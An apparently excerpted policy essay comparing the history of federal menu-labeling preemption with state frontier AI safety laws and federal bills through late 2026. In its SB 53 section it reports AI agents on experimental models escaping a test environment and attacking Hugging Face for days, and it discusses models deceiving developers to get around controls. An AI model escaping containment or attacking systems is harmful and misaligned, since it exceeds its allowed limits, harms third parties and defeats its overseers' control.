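In 2015, New York City rewrote its rule to match the federal one and take effect on the same day. According to Associations Now (2017), the city later feared that the federal rule would never take effect. Two weeks after the federal rule was postponed in May 2017, Mayor Bill de Blasio announced that the city would go ahead with its own rule and start issuing fines on August 21.

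Trade groups for convenience stores, supermarkets and restaurants sued in July. They argued that the compliance date was part of the federal requirement, so a city rule that demanded compliance nine months earlier was "not identical" to it. They also argued that their members would waste money if the FDA changed the rule. The supermarkets' association estimated that analyzing one item could cost up to $1,000, and the companies could not recover these costs from the city even if they won.

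The federal government sided with the trade groups. In the restaurant association's earlier lawsuit, the FDA had supported New York's right to require calorie labels, but section 4205 had since changed the law. The Justice Department now told the court that setting a compliance date was "no mere ministerial detail" and that the city could not choose its own. The law firm Morgan Lewis asked whether a federal agency could preempt local rules while repeatedly delaying enforcement of its own, so that neither government regulated. The Justice Department answered that the FDA was still regulating because it was using the time to resolve problems with the affected businesses.

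The trade groups had the better argument from the text, because the FDA's regulations had long treated a local rule as "not identical" if it differed from the federal statute or any regulation implementing it, and New York would have fined stores for something federal law still allowed. But the city's position fit the law's purpose better. Congress had passed section 4205 to give customers calorie counts, and the federal position let an agency block those counts by postponing its own rule.

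The two sides settled before any court decided which was right. Under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation* (2017), signed on August 25, the city agreed not to fine the groups' members in chains of 20 or more until May 7, 2018. It could still fine smaller chains and businesses outside the groups. The trade groups agreed to encourage members that already posted calories to continue. Neither side conceded the legal point, but the trade groups got the delay they wanted. The supermarkets' association called the settlement a "strong deterrent" for others, according to Food Dive.

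On the same day, FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb said the agency would issue further guidance in time for businesses to meet the 2018 deadline. He also defended uniformity, arguing that different local labels would confuse travelers and raise food costs (Yeshua, 2017, *FDA Announces Forthcoming Menu Labeling Guidance*). Two consumer groups that had sued the FDA over the delay agreed to pause their case, according to IFT's *FDA Agrees to Enforce Menu Labeling Rule in May 2018*. The litigation may have helped prevent a fourth postponement. The national rule took effect on schedule, more than eight years after Congress passed it.

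### What calorie labels achieved

Labels have had little effect on what people order. *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling* reports that a recent Cochrane review estimated that labels reduced the calories people selected by 1.8 percent, or about 11 calories in a typical meal. Most of the studies the review pooled took place in laboratories, and an earlier review of high-quality studies in real restaurants and cafeterias found no change. The English study found no evidence that the country's labeling law had reduced the calories people bought.

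American evidence from ordinary restaurants is consistent with a very small effect or none. *Evaluation of the impact of calorie labeling on McDonald's restaurant menus* compared purchases at McDonald's before and after it began labeling with purchases at five chains without labels. Adults at McDonald's bought 19 fewer calories per visit, relative to the other chains, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 112 fewer to 75 more. A study this imprecise could easily miss a reduction of 11 calories.

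Labeling may have changed what restaurants offered more than what customers ordered. *Changes in Calorie Content of Menu Items at Large Chain Restaurants* (Grummon, Petimar et al., 2021) followed 59 American chains from 2012 to 2019. The chains did not reduce the calories in items they already sold, but items introduced after labeling averaged 113 fewer calories, or about 25 percent fewer, than items introduced before it. This is the most encouraging result, though tastes may have changed over the same years for other reasons, and new items are only part of a menu.

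An earlier comparison by Namba and colleagues found something similar. At five chains subject to local labeling laws, the share of entrées that met the researchers' standard for healthier food rose from 13 to 20 percent, while it barely changed at four chains without labels. Average calories did not fall in either group. The sample of nine chains was small.

Calorie counts also convey little about how nutritious a meal is. Ho and colleagues examined 24,076 items from 257 chains and found that calories explained less than 1 percent of the variation in nutritional quality. This finding supports the case for the fuller labels that Philadelphia and King County had required, but customers might not have used them, given their weak response to calorie counts.

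In 2014 the FDA predicted that menu labels would produce about $596 million a year in benefits, at a cost of about $85 million. If customers barely change their orders, most of those benefits would have to come from restaurants changing their menus, and researchers have not yet measured how much that improves health.

### Whether the trade was worth making

New York's first rule covered 2,375 establishments, while the FDA expected the national rule to cover nearly 300,000. Local laws alone would probably have taken decades to reach that many, and in some states they might never have passed. A ceiling also makes more sense for menus than for most of the tobacco rules that Congress and the states preempted. Chains design menus centrally, a uniform format helps customers compare meals, and cities had tried the policy before Congress adopted it. In 1965, by contrast, Congress replaced a strong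 cigarette warning with a weaker one before anyone had tried the strong one.

The ceiling was also narrow. States could still set menu-labeling rules for smaller chains, require safety warnings, and use other policies to improve diets, such as taxes on unhealthy food.

A federal floor with the same calorie rule would have covered just as many restaurants and let Philadelphia keep its longer labels. But the restaurant industry would have had little reason to support it, since chains would still have faced different rules in different cities. Nobody can know whether Congress would have passed a floor over the industry's opposition. If Congress could not have passed a national rule without the ceiling, the compromise was probably worthwhile, because the stronger labels the ceiling blocked might have achieved little more than calorie counts did.

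That defense does not justify the eight years without a federal rule. Congress could have left state and local laws in force until federal enforcement began, much as it had in 1990, and chains would still have ended up with a uniform rule. The delay probably did little harm to public health, because the labels had such small effects. A similar gap in a frontier AI law could be far more serious. If Congress barred state incident reporting rules at once and left the federal deadline to an agency, developers could release several generations of models before they had to report a failure.

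## What state frontier AI laws require and how they have built on one another

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, a think tank report from October 2026, covers only those three. Legislators in each state borrowed from earlier texts, including a California bill that never became law.

### California's vetoed bill and its replacement

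California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. According to CSIS, it would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of at least $100 million, along with some cheaper fine-tuned versions. Developers would have had to report incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have placed duties on outside auditors and required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have considered it too burdensome at the time.

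Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would manage risks in their own way and disclose how, and others would check their claims.

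State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. SB 53 omits the earlier bill's shutdown duty and its duties for computing companies, and it sets a longer reporting deadline. Legislators added an outside audit requirement in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. They also dropped a plan to let the attorney general update the law's definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A state department instead recommends updated definitions to the legislature.

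SB 53 was not weaker in every respect. According to CSIS, it was the first of the state bills to treat loss of control over a model as a catastrophic risk. It also covers dangers from models that a developer uses only internally, and this coverage later proved important.

But SB 53 did little to meet Newsom's stated objection to the scope of SB 1047, and more to address the industry's complaints about its burden. It has the same 10²⁶ threshold and puts most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's text that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

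### The three laws compared

The table draws on the statutes as printed in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
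| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
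| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filing on ownership and contacts | No | Every two years, with fees | Every year, with fees |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Each state requires the framework to address the same ten topics and describes them in almost the same words. The developer chooses its own limits, and the state can fine it for ignoring them. No state sets the danger level at which a developer must stop.

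Only the state attorney general can seek these fines, and only from developers above the revenue threshold. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents, but the penalty sections do not apply to it. A $1 million fine would be about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Bad publicity or the cost of an investigation may deter developers more than the fines do.

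### How New York adopted California's text

New York's legislature passed its original RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had enacted a frontier AI law. That version was closer to SB 1047. It covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and some cheaper models trained on a larger model's outputs. Earlier drafts had also required outside audits, which industry fiercely opposed, and protected whistleblowers.

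Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the original article with one modeled on SB 53.

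New York still kept the 72-hour deadline, which had also appeared in SB 1047. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each of the ten topics, while California requires only a description. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law at developers' expense. The office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, so developers' duties could grow without another vote in the legislature.

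Hochul and the legislature agreed to amend the act before California's law took effect, and she signed the changes less than three months after it did. New York's legislators may have had good reasons to copy California's text, such as sparing companies a second set of definitions, but they could not have been responding to results from California.

### What Illinois added

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, after it passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk. The law combines California's whistleblower protections with New York's 72-hour deadline, company filings and higher fines. It also extends the state's general whistleblower law to any employee who reports a violation in good faith. California's new protections cover only staff whose work involves the risk of safety incidents, though the state's older whistleblower law still covers other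 employees.

The main addition is an annual audit. The developer hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy.

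The audit examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, and how well its internal controls work. The auditor does not have to judge whether the developer's framework is strict enough, so a developer with lenient limits could pass as long as it followed them.

Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local radio report, describes amendments to the bill that addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the state emergency agency, the developer Anthropic and others. The amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor, ruled out private lawsuits and moved the start from 2027 to 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives the field about a year and a half to train auditors.

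As introduced in February 2026, a very different Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms if it published a safety protocol and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. State legislation can therefore reduce a developer's responsibilities as well as add to them.

### Ceilings on cities

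SB 53 is a ceiling for local governments. It overrides any city or county rule adopted since January 1, 2025, that is "specifically related to" how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could not require an outside audit or even copy the state's deadline for reporting incidents into its own code.

The clause is narrow. A city can still regulate how its police use AI, for example, because such a rule doesn't concern how developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois went further by making the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State", whatever the purpose of the rule. New York's act has no similar clause.

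Unlike most of the tobacco ceilings, these came with duties stricter than those in any earlier state law on the subject. They seem to have displaced little, since cities had not begun passing frontier safety rules the way they had passed smoking bans. A city would also have trouble finding staff who could judge a safety framework. Still, in restricting their own cities, legislators in California and Illinois accepted the argument for uniformity that Congress may use against the states.

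### When a federal rule can replace a state one

SB 53 also lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated rule complies with California's reporting section as long as it meets the federal standard, and it need not send California a separate report if the federal rule does not require one.

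California keeps some control. A developer that fails to meet the designated federal standard also violates state law, so the attorney general can seek a fine even if the standard is only guidance that no federal agency would enforce. If the standard later becomes too weak, the office must withdraw the designation.

The provision covers only incident reports. A developer would still have to publish its framework, report on each new model and send California its summaries of internal risks, even if federal law required the same documents.

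New York and Illinois have similar provisions that let a federal rule stand in for state requirements. New York's also covers only incident reports, and the developer must send the state a copy of whatever it sends to federal authorities. Illinois's covers the entire act, but only if the federal rule requires independent audits at least equivalent to the state's.

Under these provisions, developers could have a single set of duties if Congress matched the states' requirements. A 15-day federal reporting deadline could satisfy California but probably not New York or Illinois, where the 72-hour rule would remain. If Congress chose 72 hours, one federal report could satisfy all three states, with a copy sent to New York. Companies would get much of the convenience of a ceiling without a weaker binding duty, but they would not get certainty, because state officials would decide what counts as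 equivalent and could change their minds.

None of the three states accepts a report filed with another in place of its own. A report to New York does not meet Illinois's requirement, although the two deadlines and the definition of an incident are virtually the same. The states could remove this duplication without action by Congress.

### Convergence or patchwork

Lawyers who analyzed the Illinois law in July 2026 disagreed about its effect. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) told clients that the three states had created "essentially a national framework", while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, described the law as adding to "an emerging patchwork" of state AI laws.

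The texts mostly support the first description. DLA Piper (2026) found the three laws very similar in scope and substance apart from the audits, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described a shared "core regulatory template". A developer can publish one framework on one website and, after an incident, send the same facts to all three states within 72 hours. The remaining differences add filings, fees and an annual audit, but no state requires anything that another forbids.

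Levi and colleagues have a stronger case if we count all state AI laws, including those on hiring software and chatbots. These vary much more than the frontier laws do, but the burden they place on companies is a poor reason to displace the frontier laws.

The costs of the frontier laws are hard to estimate because two of the three have yet to take effect. The audit will probably be the largest cost, and it results from a stricter duty rather than from differences between state laws. Developers would still have to pay for it if Congress required the same audit nationwide.

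State laws might not keep converging. CSIS describes a Michigan bill that would cover developers based on their computing spending, starting with models that cost more than $5 million, and would let them decide whether and how to report incidents. New York's new office could also add requirements that California lacks. There is not yet a patchwork like the one that a dozen states with different audit rules would create.

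CSIS calls the states laboratories and observes that the most demanding proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. That pattern is evidence of what legislators can pass but shows little about which rules prevent harm, so it only partly supports the claim that states are running experiments and learning from one another.

The effects of state frontier AI laws are also harder to measure than those of smoking bans. Researchers could compare bar workers in towns with and without a ban because the air was different. A developer generally offers the same model in Illinois and Ohio, so an audit that made it safer would benefit both states, and a comparison between them would show no effect. Sponsors of the Illinois law see this wider reach as an advantage. Capitol News Illinois reported their estimate that the three states have about 20 percent of the country's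 population but 40 percent of its AI market, which the sponsors consider enough to set a national standard in practice. The market figure is a rough estimate from people promoting the law, but people everywhere can read a published framework.

States can still learn whether a procedure works. Illinois will find out whether there are enough qualified auditors and whether companies give them what they need, and New York will find out whether a report written within 72 hours contains anything useful.

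### The first year under SB 53

Major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily when SB 53 took effect in January 2026, as the law's text states, so the existence of these frameworks is weak evidence that the law changed what companies do. The law's clearest contribution was to let the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published promises.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The group wants stricter rules, but at least one public accusation fits its prediction. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed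 to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court has ruled on the allegation.

A more serious test came in July 2026. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

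It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this. Most of the law's reporting triggers require death, injury or catastrophic harm. An attack that caused none of these would be reportable only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so any gap now exists in all three states. While the Illinois bill was still awaiting the governor's signature, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June federal draft drops the actual-harm requirement.

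In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. On November 16, he sued the company in San Francisco, accusing it of operating without "proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

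The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. SB 53 may still matter, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes. But the state's most important case against a frontier developer so far rests mainly on general laws that long predate SB 53. A federal ceiling that displaced SB 53 but preserved generally applicable laws might allow such a case to proceed, though it might block the case if it also limited liability.

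Official figures on incidents are not yet available. California's first summary of incident reports is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The underlying reports are exempt from public records laws, and the summaries will be anonymous. Because there are so few developers, officials may have to leave out much useful detail to prevent readers from identifying the companies.

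*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, argues that the law is mainly meant to produce evidence for later policy. It treats some basic questions as open, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and California's emergency office, so the contributors know the subject well but are not all disinterested. By the report's own standard, it is too early to call SB 53 a success or a failure.

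### Experiments that a ceiling would end

If Congress imposed a ceiling in 2027, it would stop several of these experiments before they produced results. How much would be lost depends on which state provisions Congress adopted.

- Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement, which is due to start in 2028.
- New York and Illinois would lose the 72-hour deadline within months of its start, unless the federal deadline were as short.
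- New York's specialist office could no longer add reporting duties as it learned from incidents.
- California could not act on its annual reviews of which models and developers the law should cover, the first of which is due by January 2027.

A federal ceiling would limit other states' options too. Virginia has ordered a study of a system for certifying independent verifiers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A federal law with its own audit requirement could apply that idea nationwide, but a ceiling without one could prevent Virginia from acting on its study.

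## Federal AI proposals since 2025 and the design each one uses

Federal proposals on state AI laws have changed direction since 2025. The first would have barred most state AI laws without replacing them with any safety duties. The main frontier safety bills before Congress in December 2026 would set minimum standards that states could exceed. Congress has passed none of these proposals, so the state frontier laws still stand.

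### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but would have let them keep laws seen as "facilitating" AI. This design is the opposite of a floor, because states could have loosened their rules but not tightened them.

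The moratorium would have imposed no federal safety duties on developers, so for frontier safety it was vacuum preemption. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were still bills at the time. The governors could have signed them, but neither state could have enforced its law until the moratorium ended.

Many state officials objected, including 40 attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors. Supporters in the Senate cut the moratorium to five years and added exceptions, but the compromise failed, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear.

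### The defense bill and the executive order

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were again trying to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. They were circulating new language that they hoped to add to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members of both parties resisted, and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said in early December that the defense bill would not include it.

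On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot override a state law by itself. Overriding one requires a federal statute or a regulation that Congress has authorized an agency to issue.

The order therefore relied on indirect pressure. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on the list. It also asked two federal agencies to consider whether their own powers could displace state rules, but it imposed no safety duties on developers.

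The task force would have difficulty challenging the state frontier laws in court. It has to persuade a judge, one law at a time, that the law violates the Constitution or contradicts existing federal law. Congress has passed no frontier safety statute for a state law to contradict. If the task force argued that a state law burdened interstate commerce too heavily, the state could point to the law's benefits.

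The order also did not stop states from legislating, as New York and Illinois showed in 2026.

### The White House framework

The December order called for a proposal to Congress, which the White House published as a four-page framework in March 2026. In it, the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and to preempt other state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while leaving general laws on matters such as fraud in place. It also asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator.

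The framework proposed some federal rules, including protections for children, but would not have required safety frameworks, audits or incident reports from frontier developers. It would therefore have created another vacuum for the duties in the state frontier laws, this time with no end date. It would also have protected developers from state penalties for other people's misuse of their models, much as the 2005 gun law protects gun companies.

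### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA), joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) quotes Obernolte as wanting "a clear federal framework" that would promote innovation and protect Americans from new risks.

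The draft would have placed a three-year ceiling on state laws about model development. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would have imposed substantial federal duties in return. Large frontier developers would have had to publish a safety framework, report on new models and report serious incidents. Within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that, they would also have had to hire a licensed auditor, which the draft called an independent verification organization.

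These audits would have been stricter than Illinois's annual audits. The auditor would have judged both whether a developer had followed the rules and whether its safeguards were adequate for catastrophic risks. Federal officials could have ordered an extra audit after an incident.

Other duties were weaker than the state ones. The draft used California's 15-day deadline for most incident reports, which would have replaced the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois. It protected whistleblowers but, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, unlike California and Illinois it did not require developers to tell staff about their rights or give them an anonymous way to report problems internally. It also left out the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require.

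The penalties are harder to compare. The draft allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation and counted each day as a separate violation. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that this may be less strict than state law, which does not clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day. But a 30-day violation could have cost a company $30 million under the draft, far more than the maximum for a single violation in any of the three states.

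The draft also defined a frontier developer as a company with more than $50 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have had no federal duty to report incidents, and the ceiling would probably have removed its state duty as well, so the draft would have worked as a vacuum for these companies rather than as a ceiling.

### Who objected to the June draft

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), even though three of its six sponsors were Democrats. Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it too. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing the AI industry also opposed the draft, but calls it the best chance yet for significant federal action.

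The critics wanted different changes. One safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer group, objected mainly to the preemption clause, which it said would stop states from passing even light rules on AI transparency and evaluation.

The sponsors had presented the draft as "the start of a serious national conversation", and they revised it over the next seven weeks. They dropped the sections on subjects such as AI-related layoffs and kept the frontier safety rules, which the Commerce Department would carry out.

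### The FRONTIER Act

The same six members introduced the revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026. A few days earlier, experimental OpenAI models had been in the news for escaping a test environment. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, cited a model that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" as the kind of incident companies should not keep secret.

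The bill divided developers into three tiers. Each tier also had the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use; pass through an annual compliance audit; register with the government |
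| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess continually whether its safeguards are adequate |

The lowest tier had no revenue threshold, which closed the June draft's gap for small companies. The sponsors also restored a kind of incident the draft had left out, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. But companies in the middle tier would have faced one audit a year instead of two, and only the largest companies would have needed an outside judgment on whether their safeguards were good enough.

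The bill also gave the Secretary of Commerce the power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state has created such a power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed only after a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and then appeal to a federal court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

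### A narrower ceiling with no end date

The June draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating" model development. Lawyers disputed what that phrase meant. The July bill instead named three subjects on which states could not impose obligations on developers: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill preserved generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, rules on how companies and users deploy AI, and rules on a state's own use of AI.

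The summary describes the bar as covering "new substantive obligations", which could suggest that existing state laws would survive. But it also lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the clause's targets. The sponsors evidently meant to displace all three, though if the word "new" appeared in the bill itself, a state could have used it to argue otherwise.

State whistleblower protections would probably have survived, because they are not transparency, auditing or reporting rules. The July bill included no such protections. States might also have kept some power over the models themselves. For example, a state could have argued that requiring developers to be able to shut a model down, as California's vetoed 2024 bill would have, fell outside those three subjects. A developer would have replied that such a rule conflicted with the federal system of emergency orders.

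The July bill covered fewer state laws than the June draft, but it dropped the draft's three-year sunset.

The ceiling would have raised some duties and lowered others. It would have added an audit requirement in New York and California and replaced Illinois's with federal audits. The federal duties would also have covered different companies than the state laws do. A company with revenue above the states' $500 million threshold but less than $1 billion in AI development spending would not have had to publish a safety framework under federal law, and states could not have required one. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI development spending would have had to publish one for the first time.

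### Who supported the July bill

Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but supported the July bill because the new clause covered only the catastrophic risks that the federal law addressed, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In its analysis, the group argued that frontier models need binding rules "as they are being developed" as well as after release.

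Charlie Bullock, who had criticized the wording of the June draft, called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, also quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who liked that the bill combined "a coherent federal standard" with rules for only a handful of companies. The bill therefore appealed both to people who wanted stricter oversight and to those who wanted uniformity.

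Trahan's office chose these quotations to promote the bill, but several include reservations. Encode AI, an advocacy group, said important issues remained. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies audits of AI companies, wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) raised the same timing problem in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, arguing that the market for private auditors would take years to develop, while preemption would begin immediately. The bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules, including those for licensing verifiers. That is much quicker than the schedule for menu labels, but agencies often miss such deadlines, and a delay could leave the same kind of gap. Congress could avoid that gap by postponing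 preemption until the federal duties applied.

ARI also objected that the bill had no sunset clause or whistleblower channel. It worried that courts might extend the clause on preemption to state laws on harms to patients and consumers. That risk seems smaller than under the June draft, because the July bill listed the subjects it covered and expressly preserved several kinds of state law.

ARI also objected to the bill's safety standard. The test was whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and the developer would first judge whether to release it. A company that expects to profit from a release has an incentive to overestimate the benefits. The outside verifier and the emergency orders would check that judgment, but the government could suspend a model only if the danger was imminent.

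The bill did not move quickly. The legislative tracker LegiScan (*US HB9925*, 2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

### The Senate draft

Senators from both parties were working on a bill of their own. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that they might introduce it as early as the following week. Days later, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

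This proposal combined a ceiling with duties that were stronger in some respects than those in any state frontier law. One was a duty of care, which requires a company to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. A developer that fully followed a weak safety framework could still violate this duty, though it would mostly have complied with the state laws.

A strong standard would make a ceiling less damaging, but only if federal officials used their powers. Congress could let injured people sue over a breach of the federal duty. If it instead left enforcement to the government and preempted state negligence claims, victims would have less legal recourse than they have now.

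In October, *Politico* published another draft federal bill, which the developer Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### The November change from ceiling to floor

On November 19, 2026, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, according to her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. The main change was that the new version does not preempt stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). In less than six months, the proposal had gone from a broad, temporary ceiling to a narrow, permanent one, and then to a floor.

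Under the new version, Illinois could keep its audits and New York its 72-hour deadline, whatever the federal rules required. States would no longer have to show that their laws fell outside a list of preempted subjects. The change made most of the July dispute over timing irrelevant, because stricter state laws would remain in force while the Commerce Department wrote its rules.

The change lost the bill the sponsorship of Obernolte, who had led the July version with Trahan, though Hashim and colleagues report that the two are still talking. In July, his office had described the bill as creating "a uniform national standard" to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, had praised it as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". For some sponsors, the ceiling was part of why they supported federal safety duties, much as it had been for the restaurant industry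 in 2010.

Several things could explain why Trahan changed the bill. Civil society groups had been asking for weaker preemption since June. The OpenAI incident had made the danger more concrete. The Democrats had also just won both chambers of Congress, so they had less need to accept Republican terms. The timing fits all three explanations and doesn't show which mattered most.

### The SAFE AI Act

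Also on November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Maloy's support shows that a floor can attract at least one Republican, but one sponsor is weak evidence of how the rest of the party would vote.

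The sponsors released a full discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the frontier bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Federal officials could also limit how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research.

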